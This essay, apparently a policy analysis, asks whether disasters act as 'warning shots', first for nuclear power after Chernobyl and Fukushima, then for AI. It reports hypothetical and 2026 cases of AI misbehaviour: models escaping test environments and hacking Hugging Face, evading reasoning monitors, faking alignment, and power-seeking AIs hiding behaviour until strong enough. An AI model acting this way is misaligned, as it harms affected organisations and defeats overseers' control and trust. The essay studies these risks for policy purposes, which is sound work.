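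Makarin and colleagues matched fossil fuel companies' donations to members of Congress with about 37,000 of the members' votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, donations increased, and members voted for nuclear power less often when they received more of this money, mostly on close votes. They had not done so before the accident. This pattern suggests that public fear made lobbying more effective, perhaps because a vote against nuclear power had become easier to defend. But companies may also have given more money to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

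After Chernobyl, British members of parliament sponsored by coal miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power than their colleagues, including those sponsored by other unions. They were no more likely than others to speak about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety does not seem to explain the change.

Chernobyl frightened many voters without any lobbying. Makarin and colleagues cite Finnish surveys in which positive opinions of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after the accident, while negative ones rose from 32% to 44%. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout, which depended largely on where it had rained. People in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear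 energy grew most among those who followed the local news closely.

Makarin and colleagues also link Fukushima to a fall in American support for nuclear energy, from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. But Gallup, which ran these polls, found 57% support both just before the accident and a year later. Most of the fall came after that, when fuel was getting cheaper.

The slowdown in reactor construction, which people thought of as cautious, may have increased the danger from both nuclear plants and air pollution. With few new reactors to replace them, power companies in democracies kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. They also estimate that the world has lost 318 million years of life since 1986 to the extra air pollution from burning fossil fuels. They warn against taking this number literally,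 and it depends on how many reactors Chernobyl prevented, which is uncertain.

### The cost of halting reactors

Fukushima provides stronger evidence about the cost of a response, because researchers can compare regions and power plants over a short period. Before the accident, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. Power companies then replaced much of that supply with imported fuel, and prices rose most in the regions that relied most on nuclear power.

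In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how higher electricity prices affected health. People used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather. In cities with 28% of Japan's population, the researchers attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the price increases. At the same rate, the national total would be around 4,600. By comparison, AI Impacts cites an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths from the radiation, and Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at about 1,200.

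The Japanese government also urged people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different saving targets and found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, most of them among elderly people. That is far more than Neidell and colleagues attributed to higher electricity prices in cold weather. The studies measured different effects, but so large a gap is a reason not to rely on either total. Both studies still suggest that the response killed more people than the radiation did.

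Germany's nuclear phase-out mainly increased air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or very roughly €40 to €100 per person in Germany, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

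A closed reactor can't melt down, so the accidents Germany avoided count in favour of the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers could have judged this benefit greater than the harm only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. Some Germans would also count the problem of nuclear waste, or oppose nuclear power regardless of its costs and benefits. European politicians have since become more favourable to nuclear power, mainly because wars have disrupted supplies of oil and gas. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's decision to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity a "strategic mistake", according to The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*.

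Stopping Japan's reactors was reasonable at first. The Fukushima accident showed that officials and power companies had underestimated the danger from tsunamis, and nobody knew for sure which other plants were also vulnerable. How much harm the halt did depended on how long it lasted. Japan didn't need a new law to stop most of its reactors, because they had to close for regular inspections and local leaders would not agree to restart them. But it had no trusted regulator to decide when a reactor was safe to run again. Japan created a new regulator in September 2012, and new safety standards took effect in July 2013. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015, more than four years after the accident.

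## What are AI warning shots supposed to do, and why do some doubt them?

Many early writers on AI safety expected no warning shots. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best known, argued that an AI with harmful aims would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, and that it would act on those aims only when it was strong enough to win. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the expected result as going from "seems fine" to "we lose" without much in between, but argues that this now looks less likely.

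In March 2020, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) started an influential discussion by asking which events could change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed the danger, and do so in time. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. He doubted this would happen because the AI would have to be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to win, and an AI in that narrow range would probably know it was too weak and wait.

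If a warning shot is an event that changes people's minds, then every warning shot works by definition. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern similarly calls the usual definition circular, because people are promising to believe in a risk once something convinces them of it. We can only ask whether warning shots work if we define the event separately from the response. Writers define the event differently. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, means any event in which people think AI caused a great deal of destruction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), means early attempts by fairly weak AIs to gain power against people's wishes, including harmless ones that researchers provoke in a laboratory. Some disagreements about warning shots arise because people have different events in mind.

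### The hopeful argument

The case for expecting warning shots to help has four premises:

1. Most people do little about the danger from advanced AI because it seems abstract.
2. Weaker AIs will fail visibly before any AI is capable of a catastrophe.
3. People will take such a failure as evidence of the larger danger.
4. They will then restrict the development of dangerous AI, and will do so in time.

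The first premise fits ordinary experience. In *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the writer recalls ignoring how unhealthy their diet was until a routine blood test showed high levels of fat. The writer learned nothing new about diet from the test but changed habits almost at once. However, a patient generally trusts the laboratory and has no one else to persuade. The writer doubts that societies with so little agreement about facts can still respond to a warning this way.

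Slow progress makes the second premise more plausible. In a 2020 remark quoted by Carlsmith, the researcher Ben Garfinkel said that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing. Gradual progress means people use weak systems for longer, so there are more chances for one to misbehave. It also leaves more time between the first failure and the arrival of an AI that could do much worse.

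*Preparing for a warning shot* adds two reasons to expect one, both based on how companies now build AI. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that wanted power might expect to lose its chance and make a clumsy early attempt to gain it. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so an AI could be good enough at hacking to escape from a company's computers but bad at judging what would happen next.

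### Why the first attempt might be a bad one

Even if most dangerous AIs were patient, the least patient one would act first. Suppose several AIs are secretly planning to seize power, and each needs ten years to prepare. Their estimates of how long they need average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks when it thinks it is ready.

| Number of AIs planning an attack | Average time of the first attack |
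| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

With 1,000 AIs, the first attack comes more than six years too early, so it probably fails and alerts everyone. The number of warnings also rises with the number of dangerous AIs, because if almost all AIs want power, some are very likely to try to take it too soon. There may be no warning if hardly any want power, but people will then have many loyal AIs to help them.

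The table assumes that the AIs make their mistakes independently. But copies of the same model would probably make similar mistakes, and a few companies supply most of the AI that people use. If all 1,000 AIs made the same guess, the first attack would come after ten years on average, as with a single AI. Fast progress also weakens the argument. A new model that needs only one year to prepare could be ready before an older, overconfident one attacks.

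An AI can frighten people without seeking power. If a military drone mistook paintball players for soldiers and killed them, the public might not care whether the drone had rebelled or malfunctioned, and could demand regulation either way. But the obvious remedy would be better target recognition, which wouldn't stop an AI from deliberately deceiving the people in charge of it.

### Was COVID-19 a fair test?

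Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the pandemic has already tested whether warning shots work. In early 2021 he urged people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though banning research that makes viruses more dangerous should have been far easier than restricting AI. Few scientists do this research, governments often pay for it, and millions of people had just died in a pandemic. AI has enormous commercial support, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow.

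Soares considered the reply that his allies were new to pandemic policy and would have more senior positions by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone relying on a warning shot has to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Critics of Soares replied in the comments on his post. One listed cases of governments acting firmly, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the tracking of asteroids. The last two didn't require a disaster. Another critic, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, had found it easy to influence. Kokotajlo pointed out that COVID-19 was only one example and that governments can be good at one hard task and bad at an easier one. A defender replied that Soares wasn't claiming governments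 always fail, but that he thought AI was a harder problem than any they had solved, so people should not count on them doing better than ever before.

Soares gave his verdict of "approximately nothing" two years after the disaster, which seems too early to judge the full response. In May 2025, less than three years after his post, the American government ordered a halt to funding for some dangerous virus research. That is far short of the worldwide ban he had in mind, and a response five years after a warning may be much too late for AI.

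COVID-19 may be the wrong comparison for an AI disaster. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) argued that the public had nobody obvious to blame for a virus that seemed natural, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it. If Google or Facebook had clearly caused millions of deaths, lc argued, politicians would compete to punish it. The better precedent, in lc's view, was Three Mile Island, which led to heavy regulation of American nuclear power although no deaths were conclusively linked to it.

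Orders for American reactors had almost stopped before the accident, but regulators did tighten their rules after it, so lc's main point still holds. But that point depends on everyone knowing which company was responsible. One commenter on lc's post imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts still disagreeing a year later about whether to blame an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident.

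Bensinger replied to lc that a disaster could slow AI down or speed it up, perhaps by convincing people that AI is powerful and worth more investment. He was more confident that a disaster would not turn a badly failing effort into a good one. He thought a warning shot could lead to success only if the world was already close to it.

### Who would recognise the warning?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. Most people who tried ChatGPT were merely impressed, but for Elmore its release was a warning shot. She knew enough about linguistics to think that a computer wouldn't talk like that for a long time, if ever, and she had already worked out what it would imply if one did. Within months, she left her job and started the group.

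She sets three conditions. The event must give people information they already know would confirm the danger, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to something they should do next.

To show what happens otherwise, Elmore imagines an AI that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. The deaths are reported one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some of the debate is about whether such patients should have been on life support.

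Elmore chose an accident whose cause is unusually hard to see. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, it was clear what had gone wrong without an investigation. Unprepared people can also react strongly to an event they misunderstand, as many Europeans did when mad cow disease helped turn them against genetically modified crops. So prior knowledge may affect whether people respond to the right thing more than whether they respond at all. Elmore also runs the kind of campaign her argument recommends, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

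The 2026 EA Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* fits Elmore's account well. It describes someone who found arguments about AI risk convincing for years but didn't feel that the danger was real until a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. This person already had all the background that Elmore thinks people need, and that hadn't been enough. One person who chose to write about the experience can't show how common it is.

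Experts don't always agree about what they have seen either. Elmore says people in AI safety had long agreed that an AI pretending to share its makers' goals would be a reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found behaviour like this, they argued about whether it counted. Different audiences also need different evidence. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers.

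Some sceptics say a disaster would barely change their view. Forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI what would change their minds. Sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it only to 0.25% if a series of escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They expected to raise it to 1% if tests showed that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

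By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely the event is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Moving from 0.1% to 0.25% implies a multiplier of about 2.5, which would take someone who started at 10% to about 22%. This illustrates Elmore's argument, since the same disaster raises an already worried person's estimate by about 12 percentage points and a sceptic's by only 0.15. But sceptics might well support strict rules after 100,000 deaths to prevent another 100,000, whatever they thought about human extinction.

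### Getting used to it

Gwern thinks people will find most early warnings funny. In 2023, Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine, threatened some users. Since it couldn't carry out the threats, people shared them as jokes and Microsoft adjusted the product. By the time a later model could imitate Sydney, this was no longer news. Gwern compares this reaction to how adults respond when a small child threatens to kill someone. They find it funny only because they know what children normally grow into, whereas nobody knows what AI will grow into.

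He also points to what accident investigators call normalisation of deviance. Workers break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the rule was too strict. After a disaster, investigators find many earlier near misses that everyone had taken as evidence that the work was safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about AI companies in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Around 2010, people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the response a "collective shrug". They admit that the evidence looked weak each time, because the escape attempts were rare, the tests were artificial, and the AI may only have been playing a role.

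A scare can also make people more sensitive to later warnings. After the mad cow scare of 2003, for example, American shoppers began to respond to the kind of beef recall they had previously ignored. People may relax after chatbot threats that hurt nobody but become more alert after an incident with real victims.

### The warning could come too late

Carlsmith thinks earlier warnings are better, because weaker AIs are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from the warnings. But he gives three reasons not to rely on them. First, noticing a problem doesn't solve it. For example, a company that penalises an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect.

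The second reason for doubt is that warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. A more capable AI can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so it will misbehave less in front of them even if its aims have not improved, and people could mistake this for success. Finally, some companies or governments may understand the danger and press ahead anyway for profit or power, which puts pressure on more careful competitors. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

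Yudkowsky and Soares add that any disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak AI, so it may teach them the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies could blame bad users or say that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the request. Yudkowsky and Soares also think warnings help only people who can work out what went wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. But when an AI misbehaves, its makers generally retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out why it happened.

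People might also hand over decisions to AI systems little by little until taking them back was no longer practical, with no single moment when it became too late. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explains its researchers' proposal to track signs of lost control and report them to policymakers before it is too late. Nobody knows when that would be, so it would be hard to tell whether a given warning had come in time.

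### Would a pandemic made with AI be a warning shot?

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The table applies them to a pandemic that somebody starts with AI's help, and mostly follows the researchers' reasoning.

| Criterion | What it requires | A pandemic made with AI |
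| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, since AI already helps with some of the steps |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful, because the emergency could occupy governments while AI keeps improving |
| Visceral | People feel its impact | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes |
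| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | They turn against further AI development | Unlikely |
| Response available | Someone has a suitable policy ready | Left out of the grading, as it depends on preparation rather than on the event |

Tracing a biological attack to AI would be hard. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look like any other. A chatbot company could search its records for conversations that helped the attacker, but it may have deleted those records or prefer to keep quiet, and the attacker could have spread the work over several accounts. A careful attacker would use a model that runs on a private computer and leaves no records with a company.

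The researchers expect little backlash against AI because doctors and scientists would use it to fight the pandemic. Governments would have a good reason to spend more on AI for detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines, which could save many lives. Most people would call that response sensible. It fails the researchers' criterion only because the criterion is whether the event would slow the development of superintelligence.

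They see similar problems with other possible warning shots. A cyberattack that cut off electricity or water would be easier to trace to AI, but companies would probably buy AI to defend themselves. Armed robots have already fought in Ukraine, where the government presents them as a way to save soldiers' lives. Each step towards using them has been small enough for people to get used to it.

Several of the grades are debatable. A pandemic takes weeks or months to spread, so it is sudden compared with climate change but not with an explosion. It would surprise most voters but not the specialists who have warned about it for years. Whether it comes in time depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, which is disputed. Attribution might be easier than the researchers suggest if the attacker boasted or police seized a computer, but it could also take a long time. The FBI did not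 publicly name its culprit for the 2001 anthrax letters until 2008.

The backlash grade involves the most guesswork. Voters could want both AI in hospitals and a ban on chatbots that help people make viruses. Politicians have used American mass shootings to justify opposite laws, depending on what they already believed.

The criteria aren't all necessary either. The ozone hole formed over years and had no victims the public could identify, yet governments agreed to limit the chemicals that caused it. Like the five conditions for treaties, the criteria are more useful for identifying obstacles than for making predictions, especially since no AI disaster on this scale has tested them.

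### Might leaders act to save themselves?

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, AI researcher Krueger argues that past disasters may be a poor guide to AI because politicians could usually wait for one to happen and still survive. A nuclear accident or an unsafe drug would not kill the whole government, but a single AI disaster could kill everyone, and there may be no smaller one first. Krueger thinks leaders who understand this should treat AI like a possible war. Krueger's precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on how to do it.

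Nuclear weapons show that leaders can believe in a danger without a warning shot. But the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads, in large part because each feared the other's, and fear of a rival's AI could have the same effect. Personal danger doesn't ensure preparation either. COVID-19 put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, yet neither country then prepared well for the next pandemic. Krueger could fairly reply that neither leader expected a virus to wipe out his country.

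Krueger also thinks that people mainly lack attention and understanding, which they can gain without a disaster. Some support comes from September 2026, when concern about AI surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Fortune (2026) notes that the departures of better-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI in 2024, had less effect. The public's state of mind may therefore matter more than the size of the event.

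### Can smaller events add up?

In the 2020 discussion, a commenter predicted many failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting. The commenter thought that no single case would convince most sceptics, but that together they would make the problem obvious. Kokotajlo accepted that a series of minor events would be just as good as a large one and was much more likely.

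Carlsmith also thinks that each failure could lead to recalls and new laws, and the worst perhaps to international agreements. By the time very capable AI arrived, the rules might be quite different from those in force when people made their predictions. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, but aviation authorities could learn from each crash before aircraft became much more powerful.

Repeated incidents change beliefs only if each one adds something new. If each incident multiplies a sceptic's odds by 2.5, someone who starts at 0.1% would need eight separate incidents to pass 50%. If both sides already expect the next incident, its multiplier is close to one and it changes beliefs very little. Habituation could therefore be reasonable for each person and still leave the public unmoved. A series of incidents is more likely to persuade people if the incidents get worse or reveal different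 kinds of failure.

The commenter also saw a risk that companies would fix the visible failures one by one until the only ones left were well hidden and slow to emerge. People would then see no new failures, so whether they acted would depend on how much they had learned from the earlier ones.

### Is it wrong to hope for a warning shot?

Elmore calls it callous to hope for deaths because they would make campaigning easier. People can expect a disaster and plan for it without wanting one, and some prefer to say they hope for moments when politicians are unusually willing to listen. The more practical danger is that someone might oppose a safety measure because it would prevent small, instructive accidents. That would mean accepting certain harm for a benefit that may never come, and the people harmed would have no say. *Preparing for a warning shot* also cautions that work on the subject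 could encourage such events.

### What would count as evidence?

These views make different predictions, though their supporters have rarely stated them precisely. The table is an attempt to do so.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed AIs fail first | Weak AIs make crude attempts to gain power, and people catch them | The first serious attempt is skilful, or people discover it only afterwards |
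| Soares: governments won't do enough | Hearings, new spending and quick fixes, with no binding limit on AI development | A binding limit soon after an event, which lasts |
| lc: a guilty company will pay | Harsh regulation after a known company's AI causes mass deaths | The company and its rivals carry on much as before |
| Elmore: people need preparation | Views change mostly among people who already knew the arguments | People new to the arguments change their views just as much |
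| Gwern: people get used to it | Each similar incident attracts less concern than the last | Concern grows as incidents repeat |
| Krueger: leaders will protect themselves | Leaders who accept the danger restrict AI before any mass deaths | They accept the danger and speed up development |

A fall in the number of incidents would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had made AI safer or, as Carlsmith fears, that AI had become better at hiding its behaviour. To tell the difference, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on catching an AI misbehaving, such as reliable ways to read its aims from its internal workings.

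One defender of warning shots estimated what would happen if AI unmistakably caused a catastrophe that suddenly killed at least a million people in or near the rich world. He gave a better than 75% chance that almost all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a better than 50% chance that it would stop for at least a year. A commenter on Soares's post had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The probability of this milder outcome stood at 7%.

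Soares's view is the hardest to test, because he could say that almost any new law fell short. To make it testable, he would have to name in advance a measure that he thinks governments won't adopt by a given date. Elmore's view could be tested by surveying the same people before and after an incident and recording what they already knew about AI. Incidents with few or no deaths can provide evidence about her view and Gwern's, but not about lc's, which concerns what governments would do after a massacre.

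## Did the AI incidents of 2026 act as warning shots?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

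The breach is a useful test of whether a small incident can change anything, because a leading AI company admitted that its models had taken dangerous actions nobody had asked for. The models took some of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data. Because the harm was mild, the response can't show what governments would do after thousands of deaths.

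### What was the breach a warning of?

People who called the breach a warning shot had different dangers in mind. OpenAI meant that capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can now get around the controls on them. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats the breach mainly as a warning to the people who protect hospitals, banks and public utilities from hackers. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general blamed OpenAI, complaining that it had "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter post from August.

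Each danger calls for a different remedy. If people can't control the most capable AI, slowing its development could help. A bank that fears hackers who use AI may want more AI of its own, to find weaknesses in its systems before they do. If OpenAI was simply careless, better security there might be enough.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations, and Meta disclosed another on August 6. Anthropic's incidents seem to have been less serious, but the company did not know about them until it searched, so other companies may have had similar incidents without knowing.

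Some security experts thought OpenAI was boasting. Marcus Hutchins called its announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that admits its AI is a dangerous hacker also advertises how capable the AI is. Axios reported that a week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

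### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the breach, paused some training of models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also delayed its next model, Astra. These steps took time and money, so they are better evidence that OpenAI changed than its choice of words. But OpenAI attributes its new safeguards partly to Astra's abilities, so it might have adopted some without the breach.

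OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw models gaining forbidden access to the internet. A security alert followed on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. Months before the breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Gwern describes, although a release deadline could explain it just as well.

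OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If an alert is among the most severe, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule addresses what went wrong in June, when people saw an alert and let the test continue.

According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But that estimate is for the August version of the system, after investigators had studied the breach, and the July version might have done worse. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2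 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### Why did people notice this incident?

Earlier attacks with AI had done more harm and attracted much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a hacking campaign against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used both Claude and ChatGPT and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had escaped its controls during testing and posted on public web pages, but put the details deep inside a 244-page document.

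The post suggests that presentation explains much of the difference in attention. OpenAI announced that the Hugging Face breach mattered, whereas the details of the Mexican attacks came from little-known security firms. An AI that escapes and attacks another company is also a better story than a stolen database. But the events themselves also differed, since people directed the attacks in Mexico and nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the attention came from presentation alone.

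If the post is right, AI companies have considerable control over which incidents become warning shots. They also have reasons to keep quiet. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details, and state investigators soon followed. Hugging Face had known it was under attack, but not that OpenAI's models were responsible. If OpenAI had never found or admitted its part, people might have taken the breach for an ordinary hack.

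### Did Americans become more afraid?

Many Americans feared AI before the breach, but few treated it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The survey of 3,008 voters ended seven weeks before OpenAI's admission. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew survey from late June, almost the same share as a year earlier.

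The table compares answers from before and after the breach. The later figures on the pace of AI and its effect on society come from Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The earlier ones come from two YouGov polls (2026).

| View | Before the breach | After the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
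| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) |
| AI's effect on society is, or will be, negative | 47% (YouGov, March) | 39% (Reuters/Ipsos, September) |

Only Quinnipiac asked the same question both times, and its two-point fall is too small to mean anything. The larger falls come from comparing different pollsters' answers to different questions, so they don't show that people became calmer. But none of these figures shows that the breach made people more afraid. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup had reported this rise by late July, so it probably interviewed people before most of them had heard of the breach.

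A question about daily life may also miss what people learned from the breach. An AI hacking another company doesn't affect most people's daily lives, but it could still make them worry about what AI will do later. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 52% still worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, as one did in the breach.

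AI use kept growing. ChatGPT was still gaining users in November, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that by October half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns. OpenAI's customers had lost nothing in the breach, so they had no personal reason to leave. Those who objected on principle had no obvious rival to switch to, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. After OpenAI's military deal in February, by contrast, angry users could move to Claude. About a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December, though we can't tell from that figure alone whether the breach put others off.

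### What caused the surge of concern in September?

Attention to AI's dangers rose sharply in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic also reported that people had tried to use its models to develop biological weapons.

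Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, links the new calls for action to Coxon's resignation and the weapons report. The New York Times article quoted by Marcus, however, says the breach set off a global debate about AI safety. If the breach alone had caused the surge, most of it should have come in late July. But at that time, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

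The breach could still have made the surge larger. People who read in July about AI escaping from a test may have found Coxon's warning in September easier to believe, just as the mad cow scare seems to have made American shoppers more sensitive to later recalls. Testing this would require a poll that asked the same people about the breach in August and about Coxon in September.

The increase in stated fear was small. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March. The September poll surveyed about 1,300 people and had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Support for slowing AI development was much clearer. Reuters reported that 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm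 humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Many AI company leaders, including executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, also called for a slowdown, and Altman said he would consider slowing OpenAI's most advanced work. A company has good reason to prefer a rule that also slows its competitors, so such calls can be sincere even if the company doesn't stop on its own. But a company can also make them without giving anything up. OpenAI gave up more when it paused after the breach, but the pause was temporary and OpenAI controlled when it ended.

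### What did governments do?

Officials reacted to the breach within two weeks. On August 3, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity called Altman in for a briefing, and the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The table lists the main responses that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legally binding? | Link to the breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 3 | Letters to OpenAI from Congress and the states | No | Direct |
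| August | OpenAI's pause and new monitoring rules | No | Direct, though OpenAI also cites Astra's abilities |
| Late August | Subpoena from Alabama's attorney general | Yes, but only for evidence | Direct |
| September | Bill in Congress to ban superintelligence | Would be, but has not passed | Uncertain |
| September 29 | White House accord with AI companies | No | Uncertain |

The responses most clearly linked to the breach concern what OpenAI did, not how fast the industry is allowed to develop AI. An investigation could still matter a great deal later, as the states' investigation of Meta did. It is unclear whether the breach would legally count as a crime by OpenAI. Hutchins points out that hacking laws generally concern people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

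Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain early signs of it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. He may have concluded that the full bill was unlikely to pass soon.

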